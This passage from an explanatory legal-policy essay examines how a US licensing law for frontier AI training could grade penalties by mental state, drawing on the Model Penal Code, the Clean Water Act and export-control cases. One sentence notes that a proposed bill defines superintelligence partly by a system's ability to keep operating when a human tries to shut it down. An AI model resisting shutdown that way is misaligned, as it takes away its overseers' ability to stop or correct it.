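# Matching penalties to mental state in a licensing law for frontier AI training

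## Unlicensed training and the mental states the law distinguishes

Training an AI model means running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Some US lawmakers want developers to get the government's permission before they train the most capable models, which policy writers call frontier models. The penalty section of such a law has to cover both a company that miscounted its computing in good faith and one that read the law and trained anyway. Legislatures often separate such cases by the offender's state of mind (*mens rea*) and attach heavier penalties to the more blameworthy states. The Clean Water Act, the main US statute against water pollution, does this.

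### The duty to hold a license

Unlicensed training is training an AI model above the legal threshold without a license. The license would work much like a license to build a power plant. The developer would apply before starting, describe the planned run and its safeguards, and wait for a decision. The agency could refuse, attach conditions, inspect the site or withdraw its permission later. No enacted US law specifies what an applicant must hand over, but a pending bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, suggests how far the demands could go. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, developers would have to open their data centers and digital systems completely to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

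Proposals tend to define who owes such duties by the amount of computing a developer uses, counted in arithmetic operations. Senate bill S. 2938, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, defines an advanced system as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in US bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The report mistakenly describes the unit as operations per second. Drafters should avoid this error, because the thresholds count the total operations in a training run, regardless of chip speed.

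The main argument for counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how many a run will take before it rents the chips, so both the company and the agency can tell in advance whether the duty applies. Capability can't be tested until the model exists. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Nobody can check that before the model is trained. Investigators can also trace computing through chip purchases, power use and cloud bills.

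A count of operations is still a crude measure. Better methods can produce a more dangerous model from fewer operations, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the regulator change the threshold. Another option is to set it in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that covers systems whose training cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, provided they also pass a revenue test. For a penalty section, though, a count of operations is convenient because it is a plain fact that a company can know, suspect or carelessly fail to check.

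No US federal law appears to require a license to train. A CSIS analysis running through June 2026 found no federal framework for frontier AI, and that month's executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models. California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws that make developers publish safety frameworks but do not require permission to train. Congress was still considering the matter at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills.

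A bill can use the word "license" without requiring a license for training. The FRONTIER Act would license outside organizations to assess AI companies, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains, but it would not license training runs. According to the text on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 would bar a developer from deploying a system until the developer has supplied the required information. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a training license. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions approval only before deployment, but Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need authorization to develop advanced models. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing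 advanced development until a regulator has rules and a review process in place.

A country may license training purely as domestic policy or to carry out an international agreement. The same bill pairs domestic approval with a push for agreements abroad, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If governments agreed on a common threshold, each would still need its own statute to punish violators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliged its members to pass criminal laws, and Congress passed the American one in 1998. A treaty might therefore set the threshold and require serious penalties, but the choice of mental states would probably remain with the national legislature.

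### Six states of mind

The most useful set of definitions comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for states rewriting their criminal law. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on mental state show the code's influence. Congress never adopted it, so the drafter of a federal licensing law who borrows its definitions must write them into the bill.

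In each example below, a driver is going 45 miles an hour on a street where the limit is 30. Only the driver's mental state changes from one example to the next.

Suppose first that the speedometer reads 28 because of a hidden fault, and that a mechanic passed it as sound last week. The driver took every reasonable care but still owes the fine, because speeding is usually a matter of strict liability, which means liability for the act alone, with no proof of any mental state. The Model Penal Code, which uses the term "absolute liability", requires no mental state for the petty offenses it calls violations. For statutes outside the Code, it accepts strict liability only where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears". The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* draws a similar line, requiring a culpable state of mind for a felony or misdemeanor but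 not for a violation.

Now the speedometer works, but the driver is chatting and has not looked at it for a mile. This is negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The driver is negligent even without having noticed the risk.

If a driver's speedometer has been stuck at zero for a month, and he has driven past the local school every morning without once wondering about his speed, most lawyers would call this gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. He is still unaware of the risk, but his unawareness is much harder to excuse. The Model Penal Code has no separate category for gross negligence. Its definition of "negligently" already requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so the Code's negligence is close to what other laws call gross negligence. If Congress writes "negligently" into a bill without defining it, a court will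 have to decide whether Congress meant ordinary or gross negligence.

A reckless person is aware of the risk he is taking. In this version of the example, a mechanic has told the driver that the speedometer probably reads far too low, and the driver thinks about it, decides that he is late, and keeps driving at the same speed. Under the Code, he is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The same risk might be justifiable if he had a badly bleeding passenger.

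A person who acts knowingly is aware of a fact, rather than of a risk that it is true. Suppose a driver sees that he is going 45 but believes the limit is 50, because he missed the news that the town had lowered it. He still acts knowingly, because he must be aware of the facts that make his act an offense but need not know the law that forbids it. Taping over the speedometer would not help him either, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge, unless the person actually believes it is not.

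Finally, the driver sees 45, knows that the limit is 30 and keeps his foot down. In most federal regulatory crimes this is willfulness, acting with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. The Model Penal Code sets a lower bar, since acting knowingly satisfies a requirement of willfulness unless the legislature shows that it wanted more. So "willfully" also needs a definition in the bill itself. (The Code has a further state, "purposely", for a person whose conscious object is the conduct or its result. It matters less for a missing license than for someone who trains a model in order to do harm.)

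Unlicensed training has more parts than speeding. The developer must have trained a model, the run must have exceeded the threshold, and the developer must have lacked a license. A company can have a different mental state about each part. For example, it may know that it has no license but carelessly believe that the run will stay under the threshold. Where the grade of an offense depends on mental state, the Code sets the grade by the lowest mental state the prosecutor has proved for any part, so this company would face the penalty for negligence. The Code also applies a single stated mental state to every part of the offense unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. England finds that this rule has caused problems in the case law, which is a good reason to state the required mental state next to each part rather than once at the head of the section.

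### Civil penalties, misdemeanors and felonies

A civil penalty is money owed to the government without a criminal conviction. Federal law divides crimes by the longest prison term a judge may impose, with the dividing line at one year. Section 3559 of Title 18 lists the classes and section 3561 gives the probation terms, both in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| | Longest prison term | What the government must usually show | What follows |
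|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | None | That the violation is more likely than not | A debt, and no criminal record |
| Misdemeanor | One year | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal record; probation of up to five years |
| Felony | More than one year, up to life | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal record; probation of one to five years where the law allows it; often a loss of civil rights |

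Felonies range from Class E, with a maximum sentence of less than five years, to Class A, with a maximum of life. The 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would fall in Class C. A person convicted of a felony can also lose the right to serve on a jury, own a gun and, in many states, vote. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can fine it or put it on probation, and it may lose government contracts.

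The higher burden of proof in criminal cases makes a mental state even harder to prove. For a strict liability civil penalty, the agency needs records showing that an unlicensed run more likely than not passed the threshold. For a felony that requires willfulness, the prosecutor must prove the same facts beyond a reasonable doubt, and must also prove to that standard what particular people knew about the law. In practice, this requires emails, meeting notes and witnesses from inside the company.

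### Why legislatures grade penalties

The oldest reason for matching penalties to mental state is that some mental states deserve more blame than others. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the Model Penal Code's mental states from most to least culpable, on the view that hurting someone purposely is worse than hurting them recklessly or negligently. Most people would accept that ranking, and would think it unjust for a statute to imprison someone who took care but miscounted their training compute along with someone who deliberately evaded the licensing requirement.

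Grading penalties by mental state also gives a company a reason to count its operations and to act when somebody raises a doubt, because an honest miscount risks only a modest civil penalty, while ignoring an engineer's warning risks a felony charge. A flat rule works less well. If every violation were a felony, a company that discovered a mistake would have a strong motive to hide it, and cautious firms might stay far below the threshold. With only civil penalties, a company that expected billions from its model could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

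Separate tiers for different mental states give prosecutors a choice of charges. Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable state also satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a prosecutor who suspects knowledge but can prove only recklessness can bring the lesser charge, if the statute contains a tier for recklessness. The drawback is that prosecutors also gain discretion. They can threaten the felony to extract a plea to the misdemeanor, and two companies with similar facts may end up with quite different results. Extra tiers also mean more litigation over which one applies. These are reasons to keep the tiers few and clearly defined, but they hardly outweigh the case for having tiers.

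### The example run

A hypothetical case makes the later choices easier to compare. The license threshold is 10^26 operations. A company with no license trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days at a cost of $500 million, or about $5.6 million a day. The law requires the license before the run begins, so all 90 days are unlawful. If it forbade only the computing above the threshold, only the last 60 days would be unlawful, because a run at a steady pace passes 10^26 operations on day 30.

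The size and length of the training run in the example are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips in the example reach 40% of their peak speed, the company needs about 98,000 of them to finish in 90 days, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for the number of chips.

The cost is on the high side. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $490 million and 246 million chip-hours, and cautions that the underlying estimates of computing are quite uncertain. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so a run of 3 × 10^26 would cost about $294 million at the same rate. A second method gives a higher figure. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars like this:

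cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If the chips achieve 40% of a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and cost $2 an hour each, the example run takes about 211 million chip-hours and costs about $420 million. The two results differ mostly because of efficiency, since the Grok 4 figures imply that xAI achieved about 57% of that peak. The run would cost $500 million at about $2.37 per chip-hour, which is within the $1.50 to $3 range that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5. All of these figures cover only computing, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

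## How the Clean Water Act grades violations

The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge a pollutant from a pipe, ditch or similar source into US waters without a permit. Section 309 of the Act (33 U.S.C. 1319) sets the penalties. The same discharge can lead to an administrative penalty, a civil suit, a misdemeanor conviction or a felony conviction, and as the statute is written, the outcome depends mostly on the polluter's mental state. That makes section 309 a natural model for a licensing law, although it has some faults that a drafter should not copy.

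### Penalties that need no proof of fault

At the lowest levels, liability is strict. The statute's official text, in govinfo's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond to a violation with either an order to comply or a civil suit, in which it can seek an injunction as well as money. In a licensing case, an injunction could matter more than money, because an injunction on day 10 of the example run would prevent the remaining 80 days of training, while a penalty usually comes after the model exists.

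EPA can also impose penalties itself. A Class I penalty can reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 in all, and the accused can ask for an informal hearing within 30 days of the notice. A Class II penalty can reach $10,000 for each day the violation continues and $125,000 in all, with a formal hearing on the record. To get more, EPA has to sue. A judge can then impose up to $25,000 a day for each violation, with no overall cap.

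A violator can owe these penalties regardless of its mental state, but mental state does affect the amount. EPA must weigh "the degree of culpability" when it sets an administrative penalty, and a judge must consider any good-faith efforts to comply. Both must also consider the violator's past violations and what it gained by breaking the law. Under a similar provision, a company that miscounted its operations and one that hid them would both be liable, but the second should expect to pay much more.

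The dollar figures above date from 1987. They still appear in the US Code and in EPA's online copy of the law, *Clean Water Act Section 309*, but the amounts in force are higher because a separate federal law requires agencies to adjust civil penalties for inflation. EPA's January 2025 adjustment raised the judicial maximum to $68,445 a day for each violation. It raised the Class I maximums to $27,378 per violation and $68,445 in total, and the Class II maximums to $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total. Agencies normally revise these amounts every January, and the current ones are in the table in section 19.4 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

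If Congress used the same amounts for unlicensed training, the agency would reach the Class II cap of $342,218 on day 13 of the example run. That cap equals about an hour and a half of the run's computing costs. In court, the maximum for all 90 days would be about $6.2 million, or a little more than one day's computing costs. Penalties of this size may deter a factory that saves a few thousand dollars a day by skipping treatment, but they would hardly deter a company that has budgeted $500 million for a single model.

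### The criminal tiers

Negligently violating the Act is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 per day of violation, up to one year in prison, or both. The Act does not define "negligently". Uhlmann (2014), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, reads the provision as covering simple negligence, and the court in *Hanousek*, the best-known appellate decision on the point, held the same.

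A knowing violation is a felony, with a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 a day and up to three years in prison. Courts read "knowingly" here as in the speeding example. According to Uhlmann, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew about the discharge, but they don't have to prove he knew it needed a permit.

The highest tier is knowing endangerment, which applies to someone who knowingly violates the Act, knowing that the violation puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An individual faces a fine of up to $250,000 and up to 15 years in prison, and an organization faces a fine of up to $1 million. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* also lists 15 years. A drafter who finds a different figure in an official summary should rely on the statute.

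Under a separate provision of Section 309, anyone who knowingly makes a false material statement in a required document, or tampers with required monitoring equipment, faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. In all the criminal provisions, "person" includes a responsible corporate officer.

Repeat offenders face higher maximums:

- **Negligent violations:** $50,000 a day and two years.
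- **Knowing violations:** $100,000 a day and six years.
- **Knowing endangerment:** double the fine and double the prison term, so up to 30 years.
- **False statements and tampering:** $20,000 a day and four years.

These increases have two odd effects. They apply only after an earlier conviction under the same paragraph, so a company convicted of negligence that later pollutes knowingly counts as a first offender. And a second negligent violation is a felony because it carries a maximum of two years in prison, even though the offender is no more aware of what he is doing than he was the first time. A licensing law could avoid the first problem by counting earlier convictions at any tier. Whether to keep the second effect is a policy choice that Congress should make openly.

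Applied to the example run, section 309 would give these maximums for a first offense:

| Tier | Mental state | Most the company could owe for 90 days | Longest prison term for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class II administrative penalty | None | $342,218 | None |
| Civil penalty in court | None | $6,160,050 | None |
| Negligent violation | Negligence | $2,250,000 | One year |
| Knowing violation | Knowledge | $4,500,000 | Three years |
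| Knowing endangerment | Knowledge of the violation and of the danger | $1,000,000 | 15 years |

The civil figures include the 2025 adjustment. The criminal figures come from section 309 alone, and the general federal statute on fines can allow a judge to impose a larger fine.

Prison terms rise steadily with blame, but financial penalties do not. A company could pay more for an honest mistake than for a knowing crime, because the inflation law adjusts civil penalties but not criminal fines. The maximum fine for a knowing violation was twice the civil maximum in 1987 and is now about a quarter below it. The fine for endangerment also looks low, because Congress made it a single sum instead of a daily one. Once a violation has lasted more than 20 days, an organization faces a larger fine for a knowing violation alone than for one that also puts someone's life in danger. Adjusting criminal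 fines for inflation would fix the first problem, and making the endangerment fine daily would fix the second.

Section 309 also has no tier for recklessness. If a manager ignores an engineer's warning and the prosecutor can't prove that the manager knew of the violation, the only criminal charge left is negligence.

### How Congress separated negligence from knowledge

The 1972 Act had a single criminal tier for polluters. It punished anyone who "willfully or negligently" violated the main provisions with a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, up to a year in prison, or both. A plant manager who opened a valve to dump waste faced the same maximum as one who forgot to close it. A judge could sentence them differently, but only within those limits.

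Congress separated negligent violations from knowing ones in the Water Quality Act of 1987, which it passed over President Reagan's veto. It kept the old penalty for negligence and created a felony for knowing violations, with twice the fine and three times the prison term. It also added the offense of knowing endangerment. According to the amendment notes in govinfo's text, the same law raised the civil maximum from $10,000 to $25,000 a day, listed what judges should consider when setting civil penalties, and gave EPA the power to impose administrative penalties.

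Congress gave deterrence as its reason for raising the penalties. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states cited a 1985 Senate committee report for the view that deterring polluters would require heavier penalties. That explains why the maximum for deliberate pollution went up, but not why the maximum for negligence stayed the same. The most likely reason is that three years in prison for a forgotten valve would have struck many legislators as disproportionate. A threat of that kind also does less to deter someone who has not noticed that he is doing anything wrong.

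Congress also replaced "willfully" with "knowingly". A defendant charged with a willful violation could try to argue that he had not known the discharge was illegal, but the new felony leaves little room for that argument. The 1987 Act therefore raised the punishment for deliberate pollution while arguably making it easier to prove. A bill that copies the word "knowingly" from section 309 would also limit the defense of not knowing the conduct was illegal.

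An AI bill that set one range of penalties for anyone who "negligently or knowingly" trained a frontier model without a license would repeat the Clean Water Act's 1972 design.

### Discharging without a permit and training without a license

According to EPA's summary, a person commits the offense of direct discharge by negligently or knowingly discharging a pollutant from a point source into a water of the United States, either without a permit or in violation of one. This definition would need very little rewriting to cover unlicensed training.

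The two offenses also have a similar purpose, and neither requires proof of harm. Uhlmann explains that EPA and the states work out how much pollution a river can tolerate by adding up all its sources, so an undisclosed discharge makes the total wrong even if no fish die. Similarly, a licensing agency could not review the safeguards on an undisclosed training run. Both systems also depend heavily on companies to report themselves honestly. Companies that do so bear the cost and the delay, and they have good reason to object if a competitor gets ahead by skipping the application. Both violations can go on for weeks or months, so daily penalties suit them.

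The comparison is weaker on evidence. Section 308 of the Act lets inspectors enter a site, copy records, examine monitoring equipment and take samples of the discharge, which do not depend on the company's honesty. Neighbors may also notice and report a smell, an oily sheen or dead fish. A training run releases nothing that an inspector could sample. Power bills and chip purchases would show that a data center was busy, but about 98,000 chips running at full load could be training one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, training several smaller ones, or answering customers' questions. To tell these apart, the agency would need job logs and internal messages, which the company controls and can delete.

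False records would therefore be more serious in a licensing law than they are in section 309, where they carry a shorter maximum sentence than the knowing violation they might conceal. Uhlmann notes that prosecutors in pollution cases often get around this by charging false statements under Title 18, the general criminal code, where the maximum is five years. A licensing bill should set the penalty for falsifying training records at least as high as the penalty for knowing unlicensed training. Otherwise a company already over the threshold has too much to gain by altering its logs. The bill should also require companies to keep those logs, because the tampering offense covers only records that the law requires.

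Another difference is that a pump can fail and send oil into a river without anyone deciding anything, whereas nobody trains a frontier model by accident. Any carelessness in training will therefore usually concern the number of operations or the license.

Under the Clean Water Act, even a small discharge generally needs a permit, so someone who knows about the discharge knows most of the facts that make a permit necessary. A training license would be required only above 10^26 operations, so a developer could know that it was training a model without knowing that it needed a license. If a bill made it a felony to "knowingly train a covered model without a license", and a court applied "knowingly" only to the training, a company that had honestly miscounted its operations would be guilty of the felony. The bill should require that the defendant knew the run was above the threshold or would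 pass it.

Section 309 also draws few distinctions among violations. Uhlmann points out that breaking any permit condition can be a crime, including failing to keep documents for the required number of years. Congress left prosecutors to pick out the serious cases. A licensing bill could do better by putting unlicensed training in a separate provision from late reports and missing forms.

### How often prosecutors use the tiers

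Criminal cases under the Act are rare. In *33 USC Sec. 1319*, TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, counted 12 prosecutions and nine convictions for fiscal year 2026 before the year had ended. Numbers this small can't show whether the tiers work, because they could mean either that most companies obeyed the law or that the government had largely stopped looking for violations.

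Uhlmann, who headed the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section before moving to the University of Michigan, studied who gets prosecuted. He and 120 law students reviewed court documents for pollution cases that EPA had investigated and federal prosecutors had charged from 2005 to 2010, leaving out state cases and cases that concerned only wildlife. They found 864 defendants in 664 cases, an average of 144 defendants a year under all the pollution laws together. By comparison, in 2010 EPA issued 1,802 final administrative penalty orders, and the Justice Department filed 172 civil suits on its behalf.

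At least three students examined each defendant, looking for four aggravating factors that Uhlmann had earlier argued should decide whether a violation deserves prosecution:

| Aggravating factor | Defendants | Share of all 864 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation lasting more than one day | 679 | 79% |
| Deceptive or misleading conduct | 545 | 63% |
| Operating outside the regulatory system | 287 | 33% |
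| Significant harm to the environment or public health | 144 | 17% |

At least one factor was present for 96% of the defendants, and Uhlmann concludes that prosecutors have mostly used their discretion well.

The 96% figure is high partly because the study counted any violation that went on into a second day as repetitive. The example run would qualify on that ground alone. Without this factor the share falls to 88%, which is still high. A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group. The government does not publish the cases it declines to prosecute, and civil settlements rarely reveal enough to classify them, so the same factors may be just as common in cases that ended with a civil penalty. The students also worked mainly from documents that prosecutors had written or negotiated, and Uhlmann was testing his own theory about an office he used to run. The study is good evidence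 that prosecutors rarely charge harmless one-day slips, but it provides little evidence about how many serious violators they decline to charge.

The most relevant factor for a licensing law is operating outside the regulatory system. The researchers applied it only to defendants who avoided regulation completely and deliberately, so a company that missed one permit but otherwise tried to comply did not qualify. About 85% of the defendants in this group either lacked a permit or sent hazardous waste to a site that lacked one. Among the 307 defendants charged under the Clean Water Act, discharge without a permit was the largest category, with 131 defendants (43%), but only 98 of the 307 counted as operating outside the system.

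Prosecutors already treat a missing permit as a central kind of environmental crime, and they would probably see a missing training license the same way. But they do not prosecute every case. Uhlmann thinks civil enforcement may be the better response when a company misunderstood in good faith whether the rules applied to it. That would include a developer with a reasonable argument about how to count operations.

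The defendant's size may also matter. Uhlmann reports that a study by Jeremy Firestone of EPA enforcement from 1990 to 1997 found that the agency was more likely to pursue criminal enforcement against small companies than against Fortune 500 companies. Nearly everyone able to spend $500 million on a training run would be large or have large backers. If the same pattern held, the government might rarely use the felony tier of a licensing law.

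### Negligence as a lesser charge

Prosecutors charged 184 of Uhlmann's defendants with knowing violations of the Clean Water Act and 129 with negligent ones, including six charged with both. He thought the second number looked high, so his team went back to see what these 129 people and companies had actually done:

| What the court documents showed | Defendants charged with negligence |
|---|---|
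| The conduct was intentional | 62 |
| The defendant also faced a charge of knowing conduct | 15 |
| The violation caused significant harm | 19 |
| The defendant had been deceptive | 21 |
| Negligence and none of the above | 12 |

Nearly half had acted intentionally. Solow and Sarachan (2002), two other former heads of the Environmental Crimes Section, found much the same in an earlier study of negligence charges from 1987 to 1997. As Uhlmann summarizes the study, most of those cases involved either some kind of deception or knowing conduct that the parties had bargained down to negligence.

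The bargain is easy to strike because the two offenses differ by one word. Suppose that on day 20 of the example run an engineer emails her manager to say that the run will pass the threshold and that she can't find a license. The manager does nothing. The prosecutor believes the manager read the email, but the manager says he never opened it. At a trial for knowing unlicensed training, the verdict would depend on whom the jury believed. To prove negligence, the prosecutor would need to show only that a reasonable manager would have checked. If the manager pleads guilty to the lesser offense, the prosecutor gets a certain conviction, and the manager avoids a felony record and cuts his maximum prison term from three years to one.

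Prosecutors also often narrow the charge to a single day of violations as part of a plea, according to Uhlmann. Under section 309, that would cut the company's maximum fine for negligence from $2.25 million to $25,000.

Defendants also have reason to fear a trial. Uhlmann's later study, *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime Redux*, covered 2005 to 2014 and found that defendants convicted at trial were more than twice as likely to go to prison as those who pleaded guilty. Some of that gap may reflect more serious cases going to trial, but a defendant considering a plea offer will still notice it.

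Two well-known cases from 2015 ended in pleas of this kind. In February 2014 a pipe under a coal-ash pond at a Duke Energy plant in North Carolina collapsed and sent up to 39,000 tons of ash into the Dan River. Three Duke subsidiaries later pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanor counts under the Clean Water Act for negligence at several plants. They agreed to pay a $68 million fine and another $34 million for environmental projects. The fine was large even though the counts were misdemeanors, because fines accrue daily and some of the violations had lasted for years. The company had turned down staff requests for about $20,000 to inspect the pipes with a camera. That refusal might have been reckless, depending on what the managers understood about the danger, but section 309 has no separate charge for recklessness.

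The other case began a month earlier, when a storage tank owned by Freedom Industries leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River in West Virginia and left about 300,000 people without usable tap water. Six of the company's officers and employees pleaded guilty to pollution misdemeanors, including negligent discharge. The longest prison sentence was 30 days. Prosecutors had also charged the company's president, Gary Southern, with felonies connected to its bankruptcy, but dropped those charges when he pleaded guilty to the pollution offenses. His plea deal therefore settled a dispute that was partly about the bankruptcy, and didn't simply reduce a charge of knowing pollution to negligent pollution.

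Uhlmann's numbers support critics who say that bargains like these blur the tiers. If half the people charged with negligence acted on purpose, the conviction no longer describes what they did, and a count of negligence cases shouldn't be treated as a count of careless polluters. But it doesn't follow, as these critics also claim, that Congress might as well have kept the single tier of 1972. Under that tier, a deliberate polluter faced at most a year in prison even if he lost at trial. Since 1987 he has faced up to three, and that threat is a large part of why he accepts the lesser charge.

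A more worrying possibility is that people who were merely careless, or not at fault at all, plead guilty to the misdemeanor because they fear a felony charge. Only 12 of the 129 defendants, about 4% of everyone charged under the Act, were at most negligent. Seven of them were charged with ordinary negligence on a single day, such as an overnight discharge of dirty water from an egg plant or an oil spill after a pump failed. Uhlmann thinks civil penalties may suit cases like these better. The small number is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because a plea agreement usually gives an account of the facts that the prosecutor was willing to sign. A defendant who gave in under pressure might look just as guilty on paper as one who deserved the charge.

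Removing the negligence tier would not obviously help. If the law offered only a felony and a civil penalty, a prosecutor with a doubtful case would have to charge the felony and risk losing, or give up on a conviction. A defendant who feared a felony conviction would have no lesser charge to accept. A licensing law could limit the damage more easily by requiring every plea agreement to state what the defendant admits knowing about the threshold, the license and the length of the run. The agency could then use those admissions, rather than the name of the offense, to decide whether to trust the company with a future license.

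## How export-control and atomic energy law grade violations

Export-control law and atomic energy law also require a license for activities the government considers dangerous. Both resemble AI licensing in ways that water pollution law does not. Export controls already cover advanced chips, and a nuclear reactor, like a frontier training run, is a very expensive project that few organizations can attempt. Neither law makes carelessness a crime. Each allows civil penalties without proof of fault and, with one exception for atomic weapons, reserves prison for willful violations. The agencies consider degrees of fault short of willfulness when they set the size of a civil penalty.

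### Export control: one crime and one civil penalty

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's penalties section, 50 U.S.C. 4819, makes it unlawful to violate the Act, the regulations or a license, and then lists ten specific unlawful acts. One is exporting without a required license, for which the section specifies no mental state. A few of the others require one, such as dealing in goods with knowledge that they are connected to a violation, or doing anything with intent to evade the rules.

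The criminal provision covers anyone who willfully commits one of these acts, attempts or conspires to commit it, or helps someone else do so. The maximum fine is $1 million, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. A convicted exporter can also forfeit the proceeds and the property used in the crime, and Commerce can bar the exporter from shipping anything abroad for up to ten years.

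Commerce can impose a civil penalty without proving any mental state. For each violation, it can demand the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The annual inflation adjustment raised the fixed amount to $374,474 in January 2025. Commerce can also revoke the violator's licenses and forbid further exports, which a company that sells mostly abroad may fear more than the fine.

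Under section 4819, the maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the deal, so it can far exceed the criminal fine. An illegal export worth $10 million could lead to a civil penalty of $20 million but a criminal fine of only $1 million.

A training run has no buyer, so a bill that copied this formula would have to define the value of the transaction. If Congress used the cost of the computing, the maximum for the example run would be $1 billion, compared with about $6.2 million under the Clean Water Act. Without a definition, the company could argue that only the fixed amount of $374,474 applied, which is the cost of a little over an hour and a half of computing.

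### *Iran Air v. Kugelman* and liability without knowledge

When a civil penalty provision does not specify a mental state, a company can still argue that Congress meant to require one. Iran Air argued this about the Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of the current law. In 1985 the airline ordered three signal generators, used to test aircraft communications equipment, from the German branch of Fluke, an American manufacturer. The generators came from the United States, and the invoices between the Fluke companies warned against diverting them from Germany, but Fluke left the warning off its invoice to Iran Air. The airline sent the generators on to Iran without the re-export license that US rules required.

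Commerce charged Iran Air five years later, without alleging that the airline knew it was breaking the law. An administrative law judge within the agency dismissed the charge because he read the Act as allowing penalties only for knowing violations. After a long dispute with the judge, a senior Commerce official overruled him, imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 and suspended the airline's export privileges.

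In an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Commerce about liability. The 1979 Act had one crime for knowing violations, a more serious one for willful violations, and a civil penalty with no stated mental state. The subsection on knowing violations was headed "In general", so Iran Air argued that its knowledge requirement also applied to the civil penalty. Ginsburg found that neither the text nor the history gave a clear answer, so she accepted Commerce's reading as reasonable. She pointed out that Congress often puts crimes and no-fault civil penalties in the same statute. The Act also let Commerce vary the penalty according to the violator's culpability.

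The court nevertheless set aside the $100,000 penalty. The administrative law judge had seen only inadvertent slips, and nothing in the record suggested a special danger to national security. The agency had also waited five years and had apparently taken no action against Fluke. The Commerce official had given no reason for choosing the maximum in these circumstances, so the court sent the case back for him to justify a figure. Iran Air was strictly liable for violating the Act, but its lack of fault still mattered to the size of the penalty.

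The ruling is a weaker basis for a new statute than it looks. In a separate opinion, Judge Silberman noted that the government had conceded it could not have penalized Iran Air without a regulation allowing penalties for unknowing violations. The regulation on causing a violation had contained the word "knowingly" until Commerce deleted it in 1980. Ginsburg also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a court facing a similar gap in an AI law would now decide for itself what Congress meant. A licensing bill should therefore state that the civil penalty applies regardless of mental state.

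The same appeals court has followed *Iran Air* under the current law. FedEx objected to strict liability for helping others violate the export rules, arguing that it handles so many packages that it could avoid penalties only by giving up much of its business. According to JD Supra, the court relied partly on Commerce's power under section 4819 to set penalties by culpability. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Violation Liability for Companies Upheld in Court Ruling* adds that the judges thought it reasonable to hold carriers to a higher standard because they are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to follow the rules. That reasoning applies even more strongly to frontier developers, because they choose their own training runs, while FedEx carries packages that strangers have filled.

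Congress has narrowed criminal liability under export law since *Iran Air*. Under the 1979 Act, a knowing violation could bring five years in prison and a willful one ten. Ginsburg noted in her opinion that another appeals court had read the knowing offense much as courts read the one in the Clean Water Act, so a defendant did not have to know that he needed a license. The 2018 law has no knowing offense, so an exporter who knows what he is shipping but honestly does not know about the license requirement now faces only civil penalties. Congress had changed the Clean Water Act in the opposite direction in 1987, when it replaced the willful offense with a knowing one.

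### How Commerce uses mental state to set the penalty

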